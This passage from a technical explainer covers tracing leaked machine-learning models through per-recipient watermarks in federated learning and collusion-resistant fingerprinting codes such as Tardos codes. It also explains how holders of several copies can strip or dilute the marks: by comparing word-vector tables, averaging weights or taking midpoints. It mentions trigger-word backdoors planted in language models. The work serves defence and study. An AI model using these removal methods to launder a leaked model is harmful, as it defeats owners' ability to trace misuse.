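To make leaks traceable, the server has to mark each copy before sending it. Say that it adds a faint pattern **p**ᵢ with strength *a* to the shared weights **g** for hospital *i*. Training then adds the hospital's own changes, **u**ᵢ. If the server simply averages the weights it gets back, the new model is

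**g** + average of the **u**ᵢ + (*a*/10)(**p**₁ + **p**₂ + … + **p**₁₀)

The shared model now contains every hospital's pattern at a tenth of its strength and will go to all ten hospitals. The patterns build up if the server adds them again each round and training does not wear them away. After ten rounds, each new copy would contain its recipient's pattern at double strength and the other nine at full strength. An innocent hospital would then score half as high as the guilty one instead of close to zero.

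The server knows the patterns, so it can prevent this build-up by subtracting them before averaging. Secret answers to triggers are harder to restore. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) notes that teaching the model these answers again from scratch each round tends either to damage it or to leave the answers too weak to detect. The server also usually has none of the participants' data, so it cannot protect the model's normal abilities by mixing real examples into this training.

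### Two early designs

*FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the server add two marks to the model in every round. The server first trains the averaged model to give set answers to images of patterned noise. This mark is the same for every participant, and the server can query a suspect service with the images to check whether its model belongs to the group. The server then makes one copy per participant and writes a different 128-bit codeword into each, but it needs access to a copy's weights to read the codeword.

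The codeword goes into the scale factors of the batch-normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside an image classifier within a steady range. The server reads each bit from the sign of a secret projection, as in the method of Uchida and colleagues. To trace a leak, the server calculates a score for each participant:

Score = Σ min(*δ*, *b*ⱼ*f*ⱼ)

Here *b*ⱼ is the projection for bit *j*, *f*ⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on the participant's codeword, and *δ* caps how much one bit can add. The participant with the highest score is the suspect. Counting correct bits is simpler but ignores how clear each bit is. In two of 16 test settings, counting bits identified only 90% and 23% of the copies, while the score identified all of them.

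The shared mark was harder to add. When Shao and colleagues used an earlier method, WAFFLE, on an image classifier trained by ten participants, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 27.9%. To limit this loss, FedTracker's server keeps a running total of past updates, which shows the direction in which the model has been improving. If a training step for the noise images would move the model against that direction, the server removes the conflicting part of the step. It also leaves the batch-normalisation layers unchanged during this training.

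In its inventors' tests, with 10 to 50 participants, FedTracker always identified the right participant, and the model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But when Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it with ten participants in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, it traced only 60% of copies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They were comparing it with their own method and may not have set it up as well as its inventors would, but the gap suggests that the perfect results depend on the set-up.

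Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Leaked the Model?*, tried to tell participants apart by their triggers, but a classifier with ten categories can give only ten different answers, so 100 participants would have to share them. With ordinary triggers, the marks of at least 87% of the participants collided, meaning that their copies also responded to other participants' triggers.

Their solution temporarily gives the model more outputs. Before sending a copy, the server replaces the model's last layer with a secret one that has at least one output per participant. It trains the rest of the model until the recipient's trigger images activate the recipient's output, while keeping the weights close to those of the shared model. It then puts the original last layer back. The server repeats this every round, taking about one second per copy.

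To trace a leak, the server attaches the secret layer to the suspect model, tries each participant's triggers and picks the participant whose triggers work best. In a test with 100 participants, this identified all of them, compared with 6% without the secret layer. It also identified every participant in a group of 600, although only 73% of the triggers still worked. In the main tests, accuracy fell by 0.03 to 2.34 percentage points.

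Yu and colleagues' method requires replacing the suspect model's last layer, which can't be done with query access alone, although they present the method as working without access to the model's weights. They also suggest adding a shared mark that the server can detect through queries, then using the secret layer to find the leaker.

Both designs are now mainly of historical interest. They were tested on small image classifiers, and neither can identify a leaker through queries alone.

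### Keeping the marks out of the average

TraMark, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, can. It reserves 1% of the weights for marks and never averages them. The server first trains the model normally for half of the planned rounds. It then reserves the weights closest to zero, since these probably matter least to the model's task. From then on, each round has two steps:

1. The server averages the participants' changes to the other 99% of the weights. In the reserved 1%, each participant's copy keeps only that participant's own changes.
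2. The server trains each copy on its recipient's triggers, changing only the reserved weights.

In the main tests, the triggers were handwritten digits. One participant's copy learned to recognise zeros, another's learned to recognise ones, and so on. The server can show a suspect model all ten digits and see which one it recognises best.

With ten participants, TraMark traced an average of 99.58% of copies across four image datasets and lowered model accuracy by an average of 0.54 percentage points. It also traced every copy in a test with 100 participants and a vision transformer, a larger type of image model. When Xu and colleagues halved the reserved region from 1% to 0.5% of the weights, the tracing rate fell to about 84%. At 5%, they traced every copy, but model accuracy was half a percentage point lower than at 1%.

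Marking ten copies took 6.85 seconds per round, which is little compared with the time participants spend on training. Sending ten different copies takes no more bandwidth than sending the same file ten times. The main limit is that the model needs a separate output for each participant. Xu and colleagues enlarged a ten-category classifier to 20 outputs, which left it 0.34 points less accurate than an unmarked model.

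EmbTracker, the method for language models by Zhao and colleagues, puts the mark in the embedding layer, which participants do not train. Language models are so large that participants usually train and send back only a small adapter. Training therefore does not change the marks, and averaging does not blend them.

The server trains a single vector once, keeping all other weights fixed, so that any text containing a certain word produces a prearranged response. For each participant, it then copies the vector into the entry for a different word. One hospital's trigger word might be "lantern" and another's "orchard". In Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The server also trains the shared adapter briefly in every round to keep the response strong.

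Zhao and colleagues tested EmbTracker with ten participants on three main models: BERT (an older language model), Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (which also processes images). EmbTracker's triggers worked between 95% and 100% of the time. TraMark's worked between 76% and 99.9% of the time in the tests where Zhao and colleagues could apply it. With EmbTracker, accuracy was mostly within one or two percentage points of the unmarked model's, but on one set of questions about images it fell from 49.7% to 46.3%.

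These rates measure how often a participant's own triggers worked, not how often the server identified the right participant. But other participants' triggers worked less than 10% of the time in the two tests that measured this, so the server should rarely confuse two participants.

EmbTracker picks each trigger from the model's vocabulary using a hash function, which turns data into a seemingly random number. The server would have to exclude common words, or ordinary text would set off the response. In the text-generation tests, that response was an invitation to click on a malicious link, so a real project would also need a harmless response.

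| Scheme | Place of the mark | Participants | Result | Accuracy lost | Server's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedTracker, by Shao and colleagues | Scale factors | 10 to 50 | All copies traced | Under 1 point | 0.35 seconds per copy |
| Secret last layer, by Yu and colleagues | All layers except the last | 40 to 600 | All copies traced | 0.03 to 2.34 points | About 1 second per copy |
| TraMark, by Xu and colleagues | 1% of the weights | 10 to 100 | 99.58% of copies traced with 10 participants | 0.54 points on average | 0.67 seconds per copy |
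| EmbTracker, by Zhao and colleagues | One word vector | 10 in the main tests | 95% to 100% of triggers worked | Mostly 1 to 2 points | One training session for all copies, plus brief training each round |

The times come from different computers and models, except that Xu and colleagues measured both FedTracker and TraMark.

### One organisation with two copies

Zhao and colleagues assume that participants do not collude. Competing hospitals might be reluctant to trust each other with a secret that could ruin both. But Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that one participant could pose as two. For example, a company could enrol two subsidiaries and get two differently marked copies without involving anyone else. If both subsidiaries trained normally, the server would detect nothing unusual.

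Two copies are enough to remove EmbTracker's mark completely. Suppose the company's trigger words are "lantern" and "orchard".

| Copy | Entry for "lantern" | Entry for "orchard" |
|---|---|---|
| First subsidiary's | Marked | Normal |
| Second subsidiary's | Normal | Marked |
| Combined | Normal, from the second copy | Normal, from the first copy |

The company only has to compare the two tables of word vectors, which differ in these two entries. It can also tell which version of each entry is marked, because the server used the same trained vector for both. The combined copy responds to neither trigger, so no query would connect it to the company.

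A single participant could do much the same if the project started from a published model such as Llama-2-7B. The public download contains the normal vectors, so the participant could replace any that differ. EmbTracker therefore depends on participants not knowing about the marks, which Zhao and colleagues assume.

TraMark has a similar weakness. Two copies from the same round are identical except in the reserved 1%, so comparing them shows where the marks are. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving participants different weights in the rest of the model too. A company with two copies could also average them. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that averaging makes most ordinary triggers fail while the model stays accurate.

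The best protection may be for the server's operator to check who owns each participant and send the same marked copy to all subsidiaries of one company. This is feasible for ten hospitals that have signed contracts, but much harder for an open project that anyone can join.

### Leaks from the early rounds

TraMark leaves the first half of training unmarked, so everyone has the same file during that time and the server cannot trace a leak. Xu and colleagues wait because the server cannot tell which weights are unimportant until the model has learned something. When participants had dissimilar data, marking from the start made the model 4.65 percentage points less accurate.

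Yu and colleagues start marking in round 20 or 40 because they consider earlier models too inaccurate to be worth protecting. This is reasonable for one of their photograph classifiers, which was 40% accurate when marking began and 56% accurate at the end. But their digit classifier had already reached 85% of a final 89%, so a thief could have taken a nearly finished model before the server added any mark. The server could have started in round 5 instead, since the final accuracy was about the same.

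EmbTracker's triggers become reliable after one or two rounds, and FedTracker adds its codewords from the first round. For TraMark, the server could mark the weights with a faint pattern until the triggers are in place, although this would help only if the server later obtained the leaked weights.

### Hospitals with different patients

Real participants rarely have similar data. One hospital may treat mostly children, and another may use older scanners. Their updates then pull the model in different directions, which could disturb the marks.

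The experiments suggest that uneven data is a smaller problem than double enrolment or early leaks. When Xu and colleagues divided each dataset unevenly between the participants, TraMark still traced every copy. EmbTracker's triggers worked at least 95% of the time with uneven data. Shao and colleagues reported little change for FedTracker, but in Xu and colleagues' tests, a model marked with FedTracker was only 67.5% accurate on pictures of clothing, compared with 91.5% for an unmarked model.

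Most of these experiments split up a single dataset, so all participants had the same kind of images. The digit test by Yu and colleagues is closer to the case of hospitals with different scanners, because it combined several collections, including handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. The server traced every copy, but this test had the largest loss of accuracy, 2.34 points.

### Who should do the marking?

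All four schemes rely on an honest server. It knows every participant's mark, which would also let a dishonest operator frame somebody.

The operator may also have its own interest in the model. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the server is also a participant and trains on its own private data. If such an operator leaked the model, it could leave out its mark or use another participant's.

*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) raises a different objection, that marking by the server presumes the server alone owns the model. The hospitals contributed the data and much of the computing, so they may reasonably want to prove their share of ownership. The FedIPR method lets each participant train its own mark into the shared model for this purpose.

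However, every copy of the shared model then contains all ten hospitals' marks, so the marks do not identify a leaker. Yu and colleagues add that a guilty participant would not come forward to claim its mark during an investigation. Xu and colleagues point out that participants could also skip or weaken a mark meant to identify them. Shao and colleagues worry that participants could slip backdoors in with their marks, but the server could do this too.

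Participants who share ownership could therefore keep their own marks as proof of their contributions and appoint an independent party to add the tracing marks. This party should not train or use the model. It could deposit a sealed record of the marks with an auditor before training starts. The participants would still have to trust the independent party not to leak a copy.

### When the server cannot read the model

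Hospitals may not want the server to see their individual updates, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from them. Two common kinds of protection affect marking very differently.

With secure aggregation, each participant hides its update under random numbers that cancel out when the server adds up all the updates, so the server can read only the total. FedTracker should still work, because its server needs only the average before it makes and marks the copies. TraMark as published would not work, because its server needs each participant's own changes to the reserved weights. It might work if the server stored those weights itself.

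Homomorphic encryption lets the server average encrypted updates without decrypting them, so it never sees the model. *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (2022) and the survey *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (2023) both conclude that such a server cannot embed a mark with the usual methods. Shao and colleagues assume that participants encrypt or add noise to their updates, yet Liang and Wang (2023), in *FedCIP*, list FedTracker as incompatible with secure aggregation. The difference between the two techniques may explain this apparent contradiction, since Liang and Wang use "secure aggregation" for any protection that hides the model from the server, including homomorphic encryption.

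FedCIP tries to trace leaks even though all participants receive the same encrypted model. It divides training into cycles of one or more rounds, and the server selects some of the participants for each cycle. Each selected participant writes a new mark for that cycle into its own region of the weights. When a copy leaks, its marks show which cycle it came from, and the suspects are the participants selected for that cycle. A second leak from another cycle narrows the suspects to those who took part in both.

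With ten participants, half of them selected each time, Liang and Wang estimate that the server would find the leaker after about four leaks. This is about right as an average, but finding the leaker could take longer. The leaker is always one of the five participants selected, so the other four places go to some of the nine innocent participants. After four leaks from separately drawn cycles, each innocent participant has a (4/9)⁴, or about 1 in 26, chance of being on every list of suspects. The leaker would be the only suspect left about 68% of the time after four leaks, and about 97% of the time after seven. If the leaker publishes the model only once, five suspects remain.

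The method also seems to have a loophole. Participants start each cycle with a model that still contains the previous cycle's marks. If one of them leaked it before training, the evidence would point to the previous group, which might not include the leaker.

It may be better for a separate party to hold the decryption key. The server would average the encrypted updates, and this party would decrypt only the result, mark a copy for each participant and send the copies out. That would keep the model hidden from the server and each hospital's update hidden from the marking party. But if the two worked together, they could decrypt everything.

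## How do fingerprinting codes identify recipients who pool their copies?

Most of the schemes described so far fail if recipients compare their copies and find the differences. Since the 1990s, mathematicians have developed codes for this situation, at first for films, music and software. These codes distribute symbols among the recipients so that a mixture of a few copies still contains evidence against at least one of the people who combined them, even though the differences are not hidden.

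### What two colluders can produce

All of these codes rely on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change a symbol only where their copies differ, because they cannot detect a mark where their copies agree. Suppose the developer gives each of the four recipients a codeword with a single 1.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
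| Bank | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hosting company | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Startup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bank and hosting company combined | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The bank and the hosting company can produce 0000, 0100, 0010 or 0110. They cannot produce the laboratory's 1000 or the startup's 0001, because their own copies both have a 0 in the first and last positions.

Boneh and Shaw introduced codes with this property in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* and called them frameproof. *Improved upper bounds for wide-sense frameproof codes* (2024) defines a *t*-frameproof code as one in which no group of up to *t* recipients can produce the codeword of anyone outside the group. The code in the table is frameproof for groups of any size, but it needs one position per recipient.

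A frameproof code prevents recipients who pool their copies from reproducing an innocent recipient's exact fingerprint, but it may not help the developer identify them. If the leaked copy has the fingerprint 0000, any two of the four recipients could have made it, so the developer cannot accuse anyone with certainty. Every code with only two symbols has this problem, as Fiat and Tassa proved for films with two versions of each scene.

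No code can guarantee identifying every colluder either. If the bank and the hosting company agree to leak the bank's copy unchanged, the leaked file contains nothing from the hosting company's copy. For this reason, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) write in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* that one cannot in general hope to identify more than one guilty party.

Collusion-secure codes therefore provide a weaker guarantee. If no more than *c* recipients collude, the developer will name at least one of them and nobody else, except with a small probability *ε*.

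### Blocks of identical columns

A developer can keep this promise with Boneh and Shaw's code. For four recipients, the code has three blocks of, say, 100 positions each. Within a block, each recipient's bits are either all 0 or all 1.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Bank | all 0s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Hosting company | all 0s | all 0s | all 1s |
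| Startup | all 0s | all 0s | all 0s |

The developer shuffles the 300 positions into a secret order before marking the copies, so recipients do not know which block a position belongs to.

Suppose the bank and the startup collude. Their copies agree at the 100 positions of block 1 and differ at the other 200. The colluders cannot tell block 2 from block 3, because only the hosting company's codeword changes between those blocks. If they put a 1 at 120 of the 200 positions, about 60 of the 1s will fall in block 2 and about 60 in block 3, whichever positions they choose.

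The developer undoes the shuffle and counts the 1s in each block, finding perhaps 0, 62 and 58. Only the bank's codeword changes between blocks 1 and 2, so the jump from 0 to 62 points to the bank. The 42 zeros in block 3 point to the startup, because only its codeword had zeros there. A large difference between blocks 2 and 3 would point to the hosting company, but the developer should ignore a difference of 4 because chance alone produces differences of up to 14 about 95% of the time.

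The blocks have to be long enough for the developer to distinguish a colluder's jump from chance. Suppose that neither the first nor the last recipient took part. Block 1 then contains only 0s and the last block only 1s, so the number of 1s per block has to rise from 0 to the block length *d*. A group of *c* colluders can spread this rise over about *c* steps of size *d*/*c*. Chance differences are around √*d*, so *d*/*c* must exceed √*d*, which means *d* must exceed *c*².

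Peikert, shelat and Smith, in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, give the sufficient block length as 2*c*² log(2*c*/*ε*), so the total length of *c* blocks grows with *c*³. For five colluders among six recipients and an error probability of one in a million, that is about 806 positions per block, or about 4,000 in total. They also prove that this code cannot be made substantially shorter.

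One block per additional recipient would be wasteful for a large register. Boneh and Shaw therefore treat the codewords of the small code as letters of an alphabet and give each recipient a word made of many such letters. The developer decodes the letters one by one and looks for the recipient whose word fits best. For *n* recipients, the length is of the order of

*c*⁴ log *n* log(1/*ε*)

Doubling the number of colluders makes this code 16 times as long. Peikert and colleagues considered such lengths impractical on the internet, where a hundred or more people might pool their copies.

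### Tardos codes

Drawing every bit of every codeword by tossing a fair coin works against a lone leaker but fails against a group. Suppose five recipients collude and, wherever their copies differ, choose the bit value that fewer of them have. Each colluder then matches the combined copy at only 37.5% of positions on average, while innocent recipients match it at 50%, so counting matches would make the innocent look guiltier than the colluders.

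Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, solved this problem by using a differently weighted coin at each position and keeping the weights secret. The method has four steps:

1. For each position, the developer draws a secret bias *p* between 0 and 1.
2. For each recipient, the developer makes the bit at that position a 1 with probability *p* and a 0 otherwise.
3. When a copy leaks, the developer compares it with every codeword in the register, gives each recipient points for every position and adds them up.
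4. The developer accuses every recipient whose total exceeds a threshold *Z*.

The biases cluster near 0 and 1. To draw one, the developer can pick a random angle *r* between 0 and 90 degrees and set *p* = sin² *r*. About 41% of the biases are then below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% if all values were equally likely. Tardos left out values within 1/(300*c*) of 0 or 1 because a single accidental match there could add a lot to an innocent recipient's score.

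Strong biases leave the colluders fewer choices. At a position with a bias of 0.1, there is a 59% chance that five colluders all have a 0, and under the marking assumption, they must then output 0. With a fair coin, all five would have the same symbol only 6% of the time.

The points depend on how rare a symbol is. At a bias of 0.1, they are:

| Leaked copy | Recipient's codeword | Points | At *p* = 0.1 |
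|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +√((1 − *p*)/*p*) | +3 |
| 1 | 0 | −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | −1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | −√((1 − *p*)/*p*) | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | +√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | +1/3 |

Suppose about 100 of 1,000 recipients have a 1 at some position in their fingerprints. If the leaked copy also has a 1 there, at least one of those 100 must have taken part, so a match is fairly strong evidence. A match on 0 is much weaker evidence because about 900 recipients share it.

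Tardos originally counted only the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes* (Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik, 2007) introduced the version in the table, which also uses the 0s. For large groups of colluders, this makes the code about a quarter as long.

A toy example with four positions shows how the scores work. The bank and the hosting company have mixed their copies.

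| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bias | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| Leaked copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Bank | 1 (+3) | 0 (+1) | 1 (+0.33) | 0 (−0.5) | +3.83 |
| Hosting company | 0 (−0.33) | 1 (−1) | 1 (+0.33) | 1 (+2) | +1 |
| Laboratory | 0 (−0.33) | 0 (+1) | 1 (+0.33) | 0 (−0.5) | +0.5 |
| Startup | 0 (−0.33) | 1 (−1) | 1 (+0.33) | 0 (−0.5) | −1.5 |

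The hosting company and the laboratory each match the leaked copy in two places. The hosting company scores higher because one of its matches is on a rare symbol.

### Why the scores separate

An innocent recipient's points average zero at every position. At a bias of 0.1, when the leaked copy has a 1, the average is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. The average square of the points is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. Both results hold for every bias and for either symbol in the leaked copy. After *ℓ* positions, an innocent recipient's total therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of √*ℓ*.

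The colluders' totals keep growing, and for large groups their combined score rises by about 2/*π*, or 0.64, per position. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) proves that, if the cutoff near 0 and 1 is negligible, the colluders' points cancel out on average over the positions where their copies differ, whichever symbols they choose. The 0.64 therefore comes entirely from positions where they all have the same symbol and cannot change it. The advantage of Tardos's way of drawing the biases is that colluders cannot lower their combined score by choosing symbols strategically.

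The necessary length follows from these two facts. After *ℓ* positions, the average colluder has about 2*ℓ*/(*πc*) points. If innocent scores follow a bell curve, the chance that one exceeds *Z* is at most e^(−*Z*²/(2*ℓ*)). To keep this chance below *ε*, the developer sets *Z* = √(2*ℓ* ln(1/*ε*)). The average colluder reaches that threshold when

*ℓ* = (*π*²/2) *c*² ln(1/*ε*)

### Five colluders among 1,000 recipients

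Suppose a developer has 1,000 recipients, wants to withstand five colluders and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of falsely accusing any given innocent recipient. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, which Tardos's original formula rounds up to 14, as the brackets in the table indicate.

| Formula | Positions needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100*c*²⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉ | 35,000 | Tardos's original bound |
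| 23.79*c*² ln(1/*ε*) | About 8,200 | Proof by Laarhoven and de Weger for any *c* of at least 2 |
| (*π*²/2)*c*² ln(1/*ε*) | About 1,700 | Limit for very large groups |

Most of the difference between 35,000 and 1,700 comes from better scoring and tighter proofs. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues observed in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that several constants in the original proof, including the 100, looked arbitrary.

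The figure of 1,700 positions is too low for a group of five. At that length, the threshold and the average colluder's expected score are both about 217 points, so bad luck could leave all five below the threshold. With 8,200 positions, the threshold is about 557 points and the average colluder's expected score is over 1,000, while innocent recipients' scores have a standard deviation of about 91. Laarhoven and de Weger's proof also limits the miss rate to one in a million at this length.

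If the developer has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely accusing each innocent recipient, its chance of accusing at least one of them could be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Reducing that overall risk to one in a million would take about 12,300 positions instead of 8,200. The code grows by only half because its length depends on the logarithm of the error rate.

Accepting more misses shortens the code. Škorić and colleagues note that film distributors can tolerate fairly high miss rates because they can collect evidence from several leaked films. In an example by Laarhoven and de Weger, a distributor has a million customers, expects two colluders and needs to catch at least one of them only half the time. About 900 positions are then enough, compared with about 2,000 under their general formula. A model developer may see only one leak, so it would have less reason to accept such a high miss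 rate.

Scoring 1,000 recipients over 8,200 positions takes only about 8.2 million additions. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) reports that better ways of scoring reduce the code length for large groups to about 2*c*² ln *n*. Some methods score whole groups of suspects together, but the computation grows quickly with group size. There are about 500,000 possible pairs among 1,000 recipients, but more than eight trillion groups of five.

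### Why the length must grow with *c*²

No choice of biases or scores can avoid the factor *c*². Peikert and colleagues proved this for a limited class of codes by describing an attack, and Tardos proved it more generally.

The attack involves *c* + 1 recipients, any *c* of whom could be the colluders. At each position, the colluders count how many of them have a 1, then randomly output a 1 or a 0. The probability of a 1 rises gradually with the count, from zero when none of them has a 1 to certainty when all of them do.

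Replacing one member of the group with the person left out changes the count by at most one, which changes the coin's weight by on the order of 1/*c*. Telling two such coins apart takes about *c*² tosses. If the code has far fewer positions than that, all the possible groups produce similar strings. No recipient belongs to every possible group, so anyone the developer accuses may well be innocent.

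For two-symbol codes and large groups, Laarhoven and de Weger cite a minimum length of about 1.39*c*² ln(1/*ε*), where *ε* is again the rate per recipient. The symmetric Tardos code is therefore within a factor of about 3.6 of the shortest possible code. Large groups still require long codes. For 25 colluders among a million recipients, with a 1% chance of each kind of error, Laarhoven and de Weger calculate a length of about 94,000 positions.

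### More than two symbols

A classifier with ten categories can give ten different answers to a trigger, so its code can use more symbols than 0 and 1. In Skoric and colleagues' version for larger alphabets, the developer randomly draws a secret set of probabilities for each position, with one probability per symbol and a total of 1. The developer then uses those probabilities to pick each recipient's symbol at random.

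The points follow the same rule as before: if the leaked copy contains a symbol that was assigned with probability *p*, recipients who have that symbol get √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and everyone else loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For example, if the answer "frog" is assigned with probability 0.02 for a certain trigger, roughly 20 of 1,000 recipients have it. If the leaked model answers "frog", those recipients get 7 points each, and the others lose one seventh of a point. Skoric and colleagues found numerically that larger alphabets could shorten the code by as much as 80%.

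This saving requires a stricter marking assumption, that colluders can output only symbols found in their own copies. The condition makes no difference with two symbols, because colluders whose copies differ at a position already have both, but with ten they might be able to output one that none of them received. *The Blob* (2020), a paper on tracing leaked cryptographic software, uses only two symbols partly because a larger alphabet would give attackers powerful new options.

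With enough symbols, a developer can even identify a colluder with certainty. Škorić and colleagues mention a code that does this with 2*c*² symbols for *c* colluders, or 50 symbols for five. That many symbols would be difficult for a classifier with ten categories, but a language model has many thousands of tokens to choose from.

In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) put a ten-symbol Tardos code into copies of a classifier for handwritten digits. They used up to 1,000 triggers and designed the code for up to six colluders. To expose as few triggers as possible, they calculated after every answer how much more likely each recipient's points would be for a colluder than for an innocent recipient. They stopped testing as soon as the evidence was strong enough either way.

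To make this comparison, they estimated the usual scores of colluders and innocent recipients by combining copies themselves, because the standard formulas are unreliable when a merged network sometimes gives an answer that none of the original copies gave. They report that the method could identify colluders even after further attacks on the merged model. They plan to catch one colluder through queries, use that evidence to obtain the weights, and then look for the others using a second mark in those weights.

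### When symbols are erased or flipped

Fine-tuning and quantisation can damage symbols anywhere, including at positions where all the colluders' copies agree. The marking assumption then no longer holds.

A Tardos code does not endanger innocent recipients, no matter how many people collude or what they do to the model, because innocent recipients' points average zero against any string produced without knowledge of their codewords. Škorić and colleagues therefore define the limit on false accusations for groups of any size. Only the guarantee of catching a colluder depends on *c* and on the marking assumption.

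Damage therefore mainly raises the miss rate, and the developer can compensate with a longer code. Suppose later changes flip a fraction *f* of the symbols at random. Each flip reverses the sign of a colluder's points at that position, so the colluders' average score falls to 1 − 2*f* of its previous value. Innocent scores are as widely scattered as before. The code then has to be longer by a factor of

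1/(1 − 2*f*)²

If 10% of the symbols flip, the factor is about 1.56, so the developer in the example would need roughly 12,800 positions instead of 8,200.

Unreadable symbols do less harm, because the developer can ignore them. If 20% of all positions become unreadable at random, the code has to be 1.25 times as long. It has to be even longer if colluders can choose which positions to erase, because the evidence against them comes from the positions where they agree. *The Blob* gives a factor of 1/(1 − *e*)² when they can erase a fraction *e* of those positions, which is about 1.56 when *e* is 20%.

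Deliberate flips are harder to withstand. In a Tardos code, five colluders all have a 1 at about 25% of positions, and 50 colluders at about 8%. If they could change all of those 1s to 0s, they could publish a string of all 0s, which would be the same whoever they were. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that the Tardos code does not withstand errors in a constant fraction of positions, however small.

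That paper constructs a robust code that still works when colluders falsify up to 1 in 75 positions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) extends this to any fixed fraction below one half, and the code's length still grows with the square of the number of colluders. Adding dummy positions where every recipient has the same symbol can make a code more robust. The colluders can't tell these from real positions where they happen to agree, so they waste many of their changes on them.

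These guarantees may require impractically long codes. Cohen and colleagues use a code by Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery that tolerates the erasure of a fraction *δ* of all positions. Its length grows with (*c* log *c*)² log *n*/(1 − *δ*), but they warn that the constants are very large. A developer would probably do better to simulate the damage expected from ordinary fine-tuning and quantisation, and choose the code length based on the results.

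### Fitting a long code into a model

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that existing model fingerprints may carry too few bits for these codes. The marks tested with PPMoE and LineageMark had 32 to 512 bits, but a code that resists five colluders needs about 8,200.

A large language model should have room for 8,200 bits. If a developer divided seven billion weights among them, each bit would get about 850,000 weights. If the added pattern were one-fiftieth the size of later changes, as in the earlier example, each bit would have a detection score of about 18, and the developer would misread almost none of them.

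Triggers are scarcer, so the choice of code matters more. Nasery and colleagues' random subsets would need about 31,600 triggers to guarantee tracing when three of 1,000 recipients collude. By Laarhoven and de Weger's formula, a Tardos code with a 1% overall risk of a false accusation needs only about 2,500 positions. The developer could use the same kind of trigger, but would give each one its own secret probability of being included in a copy, instead of always one in six, and would score the answers by Tardos's rule.

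Few published schemes for neural networks use such codes. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which combines Tardos codes with cryptographic credentials for participants in federated learning, points out that neither FedTracker nor the secret-layer scheme of Yu and colleagues has a collusion-secure code. DeepMarks uses anti-collusion codes based on block designs. However, it assumes that the developer reads every codeword without error, and it does not limit false accusations for groups of arbitrary size. BlackCATT, by Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, gives each participant in federated learning a Tardos codeword that the developer can read using triggers.

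## What happens to the fingerprints when recipients average their weights?

Fingerprinting codes are designed for colluders who choose one symbol at each position. People who hold copies of a model have an easier option, which is to average them weight by weight. They don't need to know where the marks are, and the calculation takes little longer than copying the files.

### How averaging dilutes a pattern

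Suppose *K* recipients average their copies, each of which contains the original weights plus a faint pattern of strength *a*. The result is

original weights + (*a*/*K*)(**p**₁ + **p**₂ + … + **p**ₖ)

Averaging leaves the original weights unchanged, so the averaged model still works, but each pattern keeps only 1/*K* of its strength. If someone then fine-tunes the averaged model as heavily as before, each colluder's detection score falls from *z* to *z*/*K*. In the earlier example, a lone leaker scored 20, so five colluders would score about 4 each, below the threshold of 4.75.

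The developer might still catch one of the five colluders, because each score varies randomly by about a point. Each has about a 23% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the developer would name at least one about 72% of the time. With ten colluders, the average score is 2, and the developer would name someone only about 3% of the time.

Averaging alone does little to hide the fingerprints. If nobody alters the averaged model afterwards, the only noise comes from the other colluders' patterns, and with a million marked weights, five colluders would each score about 450. Fine-tuning their copies separately before averaging helps them less than fine-tuning the averaged model. If the separate changes are unrelated, they partly cancel out, as the fingerprints do, and each colluder scores about 20/√5, or 9.

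The developer can compensate by marking more weights. Scores grow with the square root of the number of marked weights, so withstanding *K* colluders takes *K*² times as many. For five colluders, the developer would mark 25 million weights instead of one million. Marking all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model would give a lone leaker a score of about 1,670 and each of 100 colluders a score of about 17.

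However, colluders can do better than averaging if every mark has the same size. When five colluders compare their copies, they will see two values for most weights, one slightly above the original and one equally far below it. They can restore the original by taking the midpoint. The patterns then survive only where all five copies happen to have the same value, which is one weight in 16.

| Colluders | Score after averaging | Score after taking midpoints |
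|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |

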